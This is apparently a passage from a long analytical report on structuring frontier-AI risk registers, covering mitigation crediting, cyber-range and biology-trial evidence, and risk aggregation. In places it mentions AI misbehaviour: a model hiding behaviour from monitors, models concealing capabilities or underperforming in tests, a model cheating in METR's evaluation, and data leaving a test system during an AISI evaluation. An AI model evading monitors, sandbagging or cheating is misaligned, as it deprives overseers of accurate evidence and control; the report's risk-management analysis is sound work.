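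The owner of the capability entry would correctly list all four measures, but a reader couldn't tell from the list that only weight security protects the power grid. If weight security failed, the entry would still look fairly safe because the other three measures would be working. The entry for economic loss has the same drawback. The scenario entries avoid it because each lists only the measures on its own path.

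### Crediting a cut to the whole entry

Suppose the developer improves the classifier and account screening, and the hospital risk falls from 3% to 0.5%. The other two scenarios stay at 1% and 2%, so the chance of at least one event in a year is now

1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 3.5%

An owner who has only the capability entry might reason that the new safeguards cut the risk sixfold, and divide the old rating of 5.9% by six to get 1.0%. The true residual risk is three and a half times that figure. A spreadsheet that multiplies each entry's rating by a single figure for the effectiveness of its controls would produce this error automatically.

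Any rating below 3.0% must be wrong, because even a perfect classifier would leave the power grid and the outside company, which together have a 3.0% risk.

Both 1.0% and 3.5% are within the developer's 4% limit, so the mistake might do no damage at first. But if a more capable model later doubled the risk of every scenario, the true figure would be 6.9%, well over the limit, while the register would show 2.0%. The entry for deaths could mislead people sooner. Dividing its rating of 3.97% by six gives 0.7%, but the correct figure is about 1.5%. If the developer had adopted a 1% limit for fatal incidents, the register would show this risk as within the limit when it was actually over.

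Even a correct rating of 3.5% for the capability entry doesn't help managers decide what to improve next. The scenario entries show them that the outside company is now the largest risk, at 2%, and that monitoring is the measure to work on.

Even the 0.5% for the hospital depends on how the two measures work together. Suppose the improved screening turns away 59% of the attempts that would succeed today, and the improved classifier stops 59% of the rest. About one attempt in six then gets through. But criminals who get past the screening may be better than average at disguising their requests. If the classifier stopped only 30% of their attempts, the hospital risk would be about 0.9%. To find out how many it would stop, the developer would have to test the classifier on the kind of people who get past the screening.

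### One mitigation behind many entries

Narrow entries prevent this mistake but make a different one easier. Suppose the developer replaces the hospital entry with five entries, one for each country where it sells the service. Each has a risk of 0.6% a year, again about 3% in total, and each owner lists the request classifier as the main mitigation.

Somebody then publishes a way of wording requests that reliably gets past the classifier, and the risk in each country rises fivefold, to 3%. All five entries are still within the 4% limit, so no owner has to act. But if the problem lasted a year, the chance of at least one attack across the five countries would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. A single hospital entry would have clearly shown the rise from 3% to 14%.

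The five owners could also falsely reassure one another. A reader of the register would see a working control in each of the five entries, but all five depend on the same classifier and would lose it at the same time.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out a procedure for this on railways. Anyone who finds a safety measure inadequate must notify the organisation responsible for the change to the railway, which informs whoever runs the measure. The people running it must then tell everyone affected, including any users they know of in other systems. An AI developer could do the same if it knew which entries relied on each mitigation, which it can find by reading down the columns of a table like the one above.

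### The measures for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity concerned one capability, but the company had to guard against more than one route to harm. OpenAI names two: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions of its own. The model's own actions could cause harm during development as well as after release. The main measures can be sorted by route and by whose use they cover:

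| Route to harm | For outside users | For OpenAI's own use |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse the model | Training to refuse harmful cyber requests; stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts; advanced cyber work open only to a small group of testers at first | Stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights |
| The model acts without authorisation | Training to stay within its authorised scope; monitoring that checks its reasoning and actions and can stop them | Isolated test environments; limits on network and tool access; monitoring of all use with tools; an alignment evaluation before internal use |

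OpenAI announced most of the measures for its internal use of GPT-6 Astra on 7 August, when it could not yet rule out Critical capability. It also paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. OpenAI's safety overview for the model adds the alignment evaluation, which can block internal use.

Protecting the weights fits awkwardly into this scheme. Someone who stole them would be a malicious user, but account limits wouldn't affect them, and they might be able to train the refusals out of the model. A register that used OpenAI's two pathways as its entries should therefore note which measures would still work after a theft.

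The refusal results show how easily someone could credit a mitigation too widely. On OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests, which use prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share not refused fell almost fivefold. This is good evidence about misuse of the released model, though attackers may find prompts that aren't in the test set. It is no reason to lower the rating for stolen weights or for the model's own unauthorised actions.

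The measures that resulted from the finding are harder to identify because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored some of this work under tighter controls. Because of the finding about Astra, OpenAI also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools and the strictest level of security for Astra's workloads. OpenAI cites both the incident and the finding as reasons for its temporary slowdown, which included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by reward).

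A register should record the reason for each measure, because the reason determines when the measure can end. If OpenAI decided that a model was below the Critical level, it could reasonably drop the extra requirements for that model. But it would still need the measures it adopted in response to other models breaking out of a test.

Some of Astra's safeguards also share a design, as the monitoring of the released model resembles the monitoring inside OpenAI. Internally, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A model that learned to hide its behaviour from one version of this monitoring might also get past the other, so the entries for internal use and public release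 shouldn't list them as independent safeguards. OpenAI takes more care over single failures in its network controls, which aim to stop one compromised component alone from giving a model unauthorised internet access.

Mitigations attached to a broad capability can also restrict harmless uses of it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix vulnerabilities. Internal monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. Stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts are closer to what a scenario entry would suggest, since they focus on the people most likely to attack someone. But they depend on OpenAI identifying those people correctly, so it makes sense to keep some limits on everyone while the capability is new.

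### Dimensions and pathways

The unit also affects which mitigations a developer thinks of. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) analyses six catastrophic risks in two ways, and each way leads to different kinds of mitigation. The six risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict.

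The first analysis describes each risk along seven general dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether someone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- **Entity:** whether humans, AI systems or both cause the harm.
- **Polarity:** whether one AI agent is involved or several interact.
- **Linearity:** whether causes lead to effects in a simple sequence or through feedback and cascades.
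- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads to people outside the activity.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Chin lists measures for many of the possible values. For intentional harm, they include checking customers' identities, strengthening model security and disrupting malicious users. For harm from interactions between several agents, they include mapping those interactions. The measures are general enough to apply to any risk with the same value.

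The second analysis traces one scenario for each risk from a hazard through an event to its consequences, and identifies where somebody could intervene. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive capabilities. A developer could reduce those capabilities, defenders could strengthen their systems, and others could limit the damage after an attack. In Chin's scenario for gradual loss of control, AI displaces human workers until people can no longer afford what they need. Few people would want to remove the useful capabilities at the start of this path, so most measures come later, such as making sure people's basic needs are met.

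General dimensions are a good way to find measures that several entries could share, but they don't separate risks very finely. Chin gives cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction the same value on six of the seven dimensions. They differ only on entity, which is human for weapons and varies for cyberattacks. Nearly all the specific safeguards for cyberattacks come from the harm being intentional. Several of the other values have no measures of their own, and the measure for a competent model is to evaluate its capabilities, which improves safety only if someone acts on the result.

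In the worked case, the hospital and power grid attacks are both intentional. Classifying them by intent would therefore suggest customer checks and model security for both, although customer checks do nothing about a theft. Following the path of the hospital attack avoids this error and draws attention to the hospital's backups, which are on the same network as everything else. Separate backups could shorten the disruption and save lives, but someone thinking only about the model's hacking skill would be unlikely to suggest them.

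The developer doesn't run the hospital, so it can't assume the backups will be there. Under the railway regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2013), an organisation that transfers a hazard to another can treat it as controlled only after the other has evaluated the risk and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution. By that standard, the developer could list hospital backups as a possible measure but couldn't yet lower its rating because of them.

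Each of Chin's pathways covers one scenario out of many, and Chin doesn't estimate probabilities. Entries based on them can therefore suggest where to put a mitigation, but not how much it would help.

### Mitigations that apply to every risk

Some mitigations don't belong to a particular path. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on 27 measures that AI developers could take. Of the 303 people approached, 76 responded, with expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination and bias. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four types of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. They also chose the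 ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

Eight measures stood out. The table gives the lowest and highest levels of agreement across the four types of risk:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70% | 86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |
| External assessment of the developer's testing procedure | 63% | 83% |
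| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 62% | 87% |
| Risk-focused governance, such as board risk committees | 59% | 79% |
| Thresholds set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51% | 78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |

Incident reporting, risk assessments and third-party audits did best across the two questions combined. Almost two-thirds of the experts included third-party audits among their ten preferred mitigations.

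These figures record expert opinion at the time, when the leading models were much less capable than Astra. Uuk and colleagues told participants to assume that each measure was legally required, that developers carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, so the results show what experts thought of the measures under good conditions. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of the people approached, so the survey may have missed practical difficulties. A figure of 91% means that 91% of the experts agreed a measure would help, not that it would cut the risk by 91%.

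Even so, the pattern is useful for a register. Filtering had the widest gap between its lowest and highest scores, perhaps because a filter has to look for something specific. Malware and the genetic sequence of a virus are easier to specify than bias. The measures with consistently high support mostly help people find and respond to problems of any kind.

It would be better for a developer to record measures such as incident reporting once for the whole register than to list them under every entry, where it would be hard to say how much each rating should fall. An entry's rating would then fall only when such a measure leads to a change on one of its paths. In the worked case, a report of an attempted hospital attack might help the developer improve its classifier. That improvement would already lower the hospital rating, so a separate deduction for incident reporting would count the same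 benefit twice.

### How much detail the railway rule requires

The railway regulation also offers a rule for how finely to divide entries. It defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an accident. Its version of a risk register, the hazard record, lists each hazard with its safety measures and the organisation in charge of controlling it. People need to identify hazards only in enough detail to show where they expect safety measures to control the risks.

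Under the European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2022), the people assessing a system can begin with high-level hazards ("CSM" stands for common safety method). If safety measures control a hazard to an acceptable level, they don't need to divide it further. Otherwise, they examine the uncontrolled aspects in more detail and repeat the process.

In the worked case, the developer could begin with the capability entry. Its risk of 5.9% is over the 4% limit, so the developer has to split the entry by where its mitigations act: the public service, the theft of the weights and the internal agents. Each of the three resulting entries is within the limit, so the developer can stop there if it also accepts their combined risk.

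These three entries match the three scenarios only because the case has one scenario for each route. If the developer added a criminal attack on a bank through the public service, it could share an entry with the hospital attack, because the same classifier and screening would apply to both. But if the developer started helping hospitals fix their software, the two attacks would need separate entries, because that help would not protect banks. Grouping scenarios that share the same mitigations is a sensible way to limit the number of entries.

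The rule works less well for deciding when to stop. After the improvements to the classifier and screening, the capability entry has a risk of 3.5%, which is within the limit, so the developer could keep it as a single entry. But the developer knows the risk is 3.5% and not 1.0% only because it rated the three scenarios separately. A developer should therefore work out how each mitigation affects each scenario before deciding that a broad entry is enough.

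Railway companies also have more ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They can rely on a recognised code of practice or compare a system with a similar one that has proved safe in use. If neither covers the hazard, they must estimate the risk explicitly. Frontier AI developers have few established codes and no long safety record for comparable models, so they will usually need an explicit estimate, which makes it more important to get the paths right.

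The rule has no obvious place for the possibility that a model has concealed its capabilities in tests. The regulation defines safety measures as actions that make a hazard less frequent or its consequences less severe. A better test does neither until someone acts on the result, so a developer who based entries on where safety measures act wouldn't create one for misleading tests. However, the hazard record must also include the assumptions behind the risk assessment, and the European Railway Agency says people must update or replace the assessment if those assumptions change. A developer could record "the model did its best in our hacking tests" as an assumption behind all three entries, and rate them all again if it turned out to be false.

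## How the unit decides which evaluations count as evidence

A rater who uses a test result as evidence for an entry has to assume more than that the model did its best. In the worked case, the model scores 60% on a hacking test. To use that score for the capability entry, the rater has to assume that the test's tasks resemble the flaws in real software. For the hospital entry, the rater must also assume that criminals can get the same help through the public service, and that hospitals are about as easy to attack as the test's targets. For the deaths entry, the rater must also estimate how often such an attack kills someone. The score is not evidence for the property entry, because the testers told the model to hack.

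Ziosi and colleagues warn that evaluation results alone can't measure risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to use them in a wider risk model. How much a rater must add to a result to reach a risk rating depends largely on what the register entry represents.

### What each kind of test measures

Most of the evidence in a frontier AI register comes from a few kinds of evaluation. Question sets test specialist knowledge, and task tests give the model a self-contained problem, such as exploiting one flaw. In a simulated attack, the model must complete many steps in a row, often on a practice network called a cyber range. Uplift trials compare people who have a model with people who don't. Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave, and tests of safeguards check whether measures such as a request classifier work. Incident data cover what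 has happened in real use.

In the table below, evidence is direct if it measures what the entry names. It is partial if it measures something the rating depends on but the rater must estimate the rest. "None" means the result doesn't bear on the entry until somebody writes out a path between the result and the entry.

| Evaluation | Capability | Harm type | Threat scenario | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
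| Question sets | Partial | None | Partial (knowledge for one step) | None |
| Task tests | Direct | None | Partial (one step) | Partial (if testers read the logs) |
| Simulated attacks | Direct | None | Partial (many steps) | Partial (if testers read the logs) |
| Uplift trials | Partial (direct if the entry is about helping people) | None | Partial (many steps, with human attackers) | None |
| Tests of behaviour | None | None | Partial (if the model itself starts the scenario) | Direct |
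| Tests of safeguards | None | None | Partial (the step the safeguard blocks) | None |
| Incident data | Partial | Direct | Direct | Direct |

The harm column is almost empty because no laboratory test measures deaths. A developer whose register lists only harms would have to write scenarios, as Meta does, before it could use most of its results.

Tests of safeguards do not count as evidence for a capability entry, because a safeguard such as the request classifier acts on particular scenarios rather than on the whole entry.

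Logs from a test of one thing can be evidence about another. METR was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's ability when it discovered how often the model cheated. During a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a testing system through an anonymity network.

Incident data are direct evidence for three of the units but are scarce. Public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. For the worst harms, a developer also can't wait for incidents to happen.

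### Testing a bottleneck and simulating a threat

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* distinguishes two ways of testing a model against a threat. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can help attackers past an obstacle that experts believe is holding them back. If experts think novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skills, testers check whether the model can make up for that. A threat simulation takes people or models through a large part of the scenario, using safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. Testers might give novices a sequence of laboratory tasks, with and without a model's help, and compare how many finish.

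A bottleneck assessment depends on the experts being right about what is stopping attackers. A threat simulation doesn't need that assumption, but it has to resemble a real attack, and the conditions of a good experiment make it less realistic. Participants get a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. The Forum admits that the line between the two methods isn't always precise. It also considers simulations so expensive that developers may do better to run them periodically, to measure the risk from AI models in general, than for every release.

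A bottleneck test needs a scenario, because a skill can only be a bottleneck to something. A developer with only a capability entry can measure how well its model troubleshoots virology experiments, but it can't tell whether anyone's attack depends on that skill. The test also needs a threshold at which the bottleneck counts as removed. The Forum describes expert performance as one option. If novices with the model do much worse than experts, testers treat the bottleneck as still in place. This assumes that people well below expert level are not dangerous enough to matter.

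Comparing a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe takes less work. This works well for capability entries, because a new model that does consistently worse on broad benchmarks probably doesn't need a higher rating. The method is unreliable for property entries, since a less capable model may still lie more often.

### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full network takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous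 AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. By December, AISI had a much harder range, "Zero Energy".

| Range | Model | Month in 2026 | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
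| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The result on The Last Ones is direct evidence about a capability. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access. This is a minimum because the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

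The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If the nine successes had been distributed at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would have had six or more about 18% of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it was better, but a register shouldn't record that the model's ability doubled in a month.

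The result is evidence on only part of a scenario's path. The range starts with the attacker already inside the network, has no active defenders, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. In the earlier hospital calculation, the result bears mainly on the third step, reaching clinical systems, which had a 25% chance.

Suppose the developer's model improves on the range as much as Mythos Preview did, and the staff double their estimate for the third step to 50%. The hospital risk then rises from 3% to about 5.8%, well over the 4% limit. But if they think a hospital's security staff would keep the model to 30% on that step, the risk is only about 3.5%. The range contains no security staff, so it can't show which estimate is right.

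If the register entry is a harm, the result alone doesn't count as evidence, because the test ends when the model controls the network. Whether anyone then dies depends on things such as the hospital's backups.

The range result also provides no evidence about a property, because AISI explicitly directed the model to attack. It does affect the scenario in which the developer's own agent breaks into an outside company, because that requires both the ability and the tendency to do so. If a developer's model finished the range, the developer could no longer assume that its agent was unable to do much damage.

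### A harder network

Zero Energy removes some of these limits. It has stronger security controls and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, no deliberately planted way in. The models had to do their own security research and build or repair their own tools. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers took this as evidence that both Astra models met OpenAI's Critical threshold.

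OpenAI's published evidence on GPT-6 Astra was mostly about individual exploits. Zero Energy tested the threshold's other condition, which concerns whole attacks, so it is valuable for a capability entry.

The hospital entry gains less. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
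- One of Windows' main security features was off, and the software lacked the latest updates.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services from the start.
- AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

That last omission matters most for the hospital, where the attackers would be ten experienced hackers working with the model. They might succeed where the model alone would fail, which is one reason to agree with AISI that its results are "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

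The cost of a successful run on the range also belongs in a scenario entry. The median was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A criminal group with a budget of up to $1 million could afford thousands of attempts at the lower price, so a rater shouldn't assume that computing costs will limit the number of attacks.

Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, went beyond the test result. Based on the security practices the centre commonly sees, he thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. A developer rating the hospital scenario needs the same kind of outside knowledge, which results from a range can't replace.

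### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of this kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, attempting five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence of steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that researchers use as a laboratory tool.

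Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. At growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

The trial's headline numbers don't establish that AI was useless. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut participants' chances by three quarters or more than doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated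 that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Whether the trial counts as evidence for a capability entry depends largely on the wording. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about giving people with basic technical training meaningful help, and the trial measures something very close to that. It still doesn't show whether the threshold has been met, because OpenAI puts no number on "meaningful" and a factor of 1.4 could fall on either side. The participants were also very different from the determined adversary OpenAI has in mind. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

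If the entry were instead "knows how to make a virus", the trial would be poor evidence, because a model could have all the relevant knowledge and still be of little use to a beginner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements.

For a scenario in which a novice makes a dangerous virus, the trial covers only the middle steps. It leaves out getting the materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, so real novices would probably finish less often than the trial's participants, with or without AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial represents an attacker who has already got past them. A developer would need a separate test to find out how often that happens.

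The results for individual steps may be more useful here than the completion rates. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But on DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. A scenario writer could treat this as a possible but temporary bottleneck, since newer biology tools make fewer such errors.

Even a precise ratio wouldn't be enough for an entry on deaths, because it has to be multiplied by the risk without AI, which nobody knows and the trial doesn't help estimate. If the yearly chance of a fatal attack by novices was 0.01% without AI, a ratio of 1.4 would add 0.004 percentage points. If it was 1%, the same ratio would add 0.4 points, a tenth of the developer's limit.

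The trial provides almost no evidence relevant to a property entry. The wrong DNA sequences look like ordinary errors, and the trial could not distinguish them from deliberate underperformance.

### What a failed test rules out

A scenario is a chain of steps, so it fails if any necessary step fails. A capability usually doesn't depend on a single task in this way, since a model that can't exploit one flaw may well exploit the next. A rater therefore needs failures on many different tasks before concluding that the model lacks the skill, but one clear success is enough to show that it has some of it.

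In April, Mythos Preview couldn't complete AISI's Cooling Tower range, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. But the model got stuck on the parts of the range that simulate ordinary IT, so AISI noted that the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking operational technology. The result is therefore very little use as evidence for an entry about that capability, but it is quite useful for an entry about the model attacking a power plant by itself, because a real attack would also require getting through the IT systems.

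A model's failure at one step rules out a scenario only if the step is necessary and the attacker has no other way to complete it. For example, a skilled human could have taken Mythos Preview through the IT systems. The Frontier Model Forum adds that attackers could combine two models, each of which fails at a step the other can do. Experts can also pick the wrong step, so a model that fails at inventing new biological threats might still help someone in ways nobody tested.

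The testers must also have tried hard enough. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will fail ten in a row about 35% of the time. A 10% success rate would be enough for a criminal who can keep trying at a few hundred dollars per attempt.

In the biology trial, nine people completed the core sequence, five of them without AI, so some novices could do the laboratory work. The trial is therefore not a failure of this kind. Its result limits how much the models of mid-2025 are likely to have changed the odds, but it doesn't rule out the scenario.

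Negative results also go out of date faster than positive ones. Mythos Preview's negative result on Cooling Tower lasted about a month. In 2025, RAND tested whether chatbots helped people with hacking challenges. It found no statistically significant benefit, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same challenges with AI agents from April 2026. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that showed no real knowledge of hacking. The new test had no group of novices, so it doesn't repeat the original trial, but it makes the earlier result a bad guide to what novices can do now. The biology result may last longer, because an agent can take over a whole hacking task but a novice in a laboratory still has to handle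 the cells.

Sometimes two results only appear to conflict. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and by December the same model had beaten AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The targets were different, so "hardened" is of little use in a register without a description of the defences. The Forum suggests developers could treat results as valid for a limited time. A register could give every negative result an expiry date and require a new test when it expires, or sooner if better tools for using the model appear.

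When the entry is a property, a clean result never amounts to a failed step, because the model may behave differently in an untested setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises reading such results alongside the evidence on whether the model recognises tests. When the entry is a harm, the equivalent of a clean result is a year in which the harm does not occur. If the true risk of a hospital attack were 20% a year instead of 3%, four years in five would still pass without one on average.

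### Entries chosen to fit the tests

One could object that the available evaluations determine the unit, rather than the other way around. Developers already have capability tests, so they define their risks as capabilities. The register then looks well supported because it contains only the kind of entry that those tests support.

One of OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category is that the risk be measurable. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers analyse their systems mostly through capability assessments, and that studies with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon. They also cite research on audits in which the developer chooses and pays the assessor. Even when everyone acts in good faith, that arrangement can favour fast, quantitative methods over slower studies of how people and institutions use a system. For example, a hacking benchmark is much quicker to run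 than an eight-week trial with 153 people.

The usual reply is that nobody can manage an entry that can't be tested. Its owner couldn't tell whether the risk was rising or whether a mitigation had worked. They would report the same worry every quarter, and people would soon stop reading a register full of such entries.

This is a fair point about entries that nobody could ever test, but those are fewer than the entries that lack a test today. The Frontier Model Forum counts advanced autonomous behaviour among the main domains for safety frameworks, while accepting that there are no established methods for assessing it. People built cyber ranges partly because they had decided what they needed to know before they had a way to measure it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how AISI moved from adapting public hacking challenges to building its own ranges, guided by the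 needs of risk modelling. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* likewise starts from whole attack scenarios, because models that do well on single tasks often fail when they have to chain them together.

An owner can also manage some risks that it cannot test. No evaluation will show whether a state intends to steal the model's weights next year, but the developer can still protect the weights and check that the protection works. It can also limit its internal agents' permissions without first measuring how often they would misbehave.

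The developer in the worked case should therefore choose its entries first and then record what evidence each one has. If an entry has none, the owner's action plan could be to build a test by a set deadline and keep stricter limits on the model until the test exists. The register will look worse than one that lists only capabilities, and managers may need persuading that the blank fields are useful.

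## How splitting and overlap distort the total risk

Once every entry has a rating, someone has to work out the developer's total risk. Whether they can add the ratings depends on how the entries divide up possible events.

A risk analysis answers three questions, according to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of the damage x. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

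R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because it treats very different risks as equal. A 1% chance of 300 deaths and the certainty of three deaths both come to three expected deaths, but few people would consider them the same risk. The triplets record probability and consequence separately. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues note in *Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* that NASA's risk management handbook uses the triplets.

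Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios are really categories. "Pipe break" in a nuclear reactor covers breaks of many sizes, each causing slightly different damage. In a footnote, they say that the categories should be mutually exclusive, so that the same event doesn't fall into more than one. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), Kaplan also wanted the set to be complete, or at least to include all the important scenarios.

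This definition treats the list of scenarios as the risk. Different methods of searching for scenarios produce different lists for the same problem, so the risk would change with the method. *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick, 2001) therefore treats any actual list as an approximation to a "true" set of scenarios that belongs to the problem itself. To serve as such an approximation, a list has to be complete, finite and disjoint.

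### Which units meet the requirement

Kaplan describes two ways to look for scenarios. An analyst can build an event tree by starting from a first event and following everything that might happen next, or build a fault tree by starting from an end state and working back to its causes. Branches from two event trees can arrive at the same end state. Capability and property entries are close to the starting points of such trees, and harm entries are the end states, so a register that contains both kinds will list many paths twice.

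Threat scenarios are the unit that can most easily meet all three conditions. To make them disjoint, the developer has to write down where borderline cases go. For example, it could decide that any attack using stolen weights belongs under weight theft, even if the target is a hospital. To keep them finite, it has to group them into classes, as Paté-Cornell (2025) recommends in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*. Completeness is the hardest condition to meet, though Kaplan and Garrick suggest a formal solution, which is to add an "other" category with its own probability.

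Harm types are usually not disjoint, because one incident can cause several harms. A developer can fix this by counting each incident only under its worst harm. In the worked case, the two entries would become "deaths, with or without economic loss", at 3.97%, and "economic loss only", at 2%. Another solution, from Kaplan and Garrick, is to let the damage x consist of several numbers, such as lives and property. The hospital attack then appears once, with a figure for each, but that row is a scenario entry with two columns for harm.

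Two capability entries will probably overlap, since most serious attacks need more than one skill. Property entries overlap with capability entries almost by definition, because a tendency does harm only if the model can act on it. A property that only makes the tests misleading adds no events of its own, although it raised the overall risk to 7.0% in the earlier calculation.

Even the three scenarios in the worked case are disjoint only in the sense that no single incident belongs to two of them. Borgonovo and colleagues show that a scenario in Kaplan and Garrick's sense corresponds to an "event" in decision theory, which is a set of possible states of the world. In that stricter sense the scenarios overlap, because a hospital attack and a power grid attack could both happen in the same year. A strictly disjoint list would be:

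| What happens in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 94.11% |
| Hospital attack only | 2.91% |
| Power grid attack only | 0.95% |
| Break-in at the outside company only | 1.92% |
| Two or more of them | 0.11% |

The last four rows add up to the same 5.9%. Adding the original ratings of 3%, 1% and 2% gives 6.0%, slightly too high because it counts years with two incidents twice. The difference hardly matters at these levels, but if the risks were ten times larger, addition would give 60%, while the chance of at least one incident would be 1 − (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 49.6%.

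### Adding up entries that overlap

With the other units, the error from simple addition is much larger:

| Entries added together | Sum of ratings | Counted more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Three scenarios | 6.0% | Only years with two or more incidents |
| Capability and property | 7.9% | Outside company |
| Deaths and economic loss | 9.9% | Hospital and power grid |
| All seven entries | 23.8% | Every scenario, at least three times |

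The chance of at least one incident is 5.9% in every row. A spreadsheet total might include all seven entries by mistake if different teams had each contributed entries in the unit they preferred.

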